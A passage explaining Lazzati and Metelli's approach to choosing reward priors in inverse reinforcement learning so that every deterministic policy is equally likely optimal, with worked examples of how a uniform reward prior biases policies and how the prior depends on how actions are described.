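The weights are difficult to choose. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between $-1$ and 1, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed for Bayesian IRL, favours some policies before the learner has seen any data. For example, suppose a very patient agent can either stay where it is forever or move to a second state and repeat one of two actions there forever. Staying is optimal only if its reward is higher than both of the others, which has a probability of $1/3$ when all three are independent and uniform. Under this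 prior, leaving is therefore optimal with probability $2/3$.

Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the bounded set of rewards so that every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal. They do this for optimal experts and for two models of noisy choice, and derive a closed-form expression for the centroid in each case. They prove that their algorithm efficiently estimates the centroid from a fixed dataset of expert demonstrations. The user can then plan with the centroid in a new environment or under a new constraint, such as a limit on the courier's spending on tolls.

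Treating all policies as equally likely is still an assumption, and it depends on how the user describes the actions. If the menu lists a muffin, a cake and a soup, the prior probability that the cake is the favourite is $1/3$. If it lists the cake twice, in two boxes, that probability rises to $1/2$.
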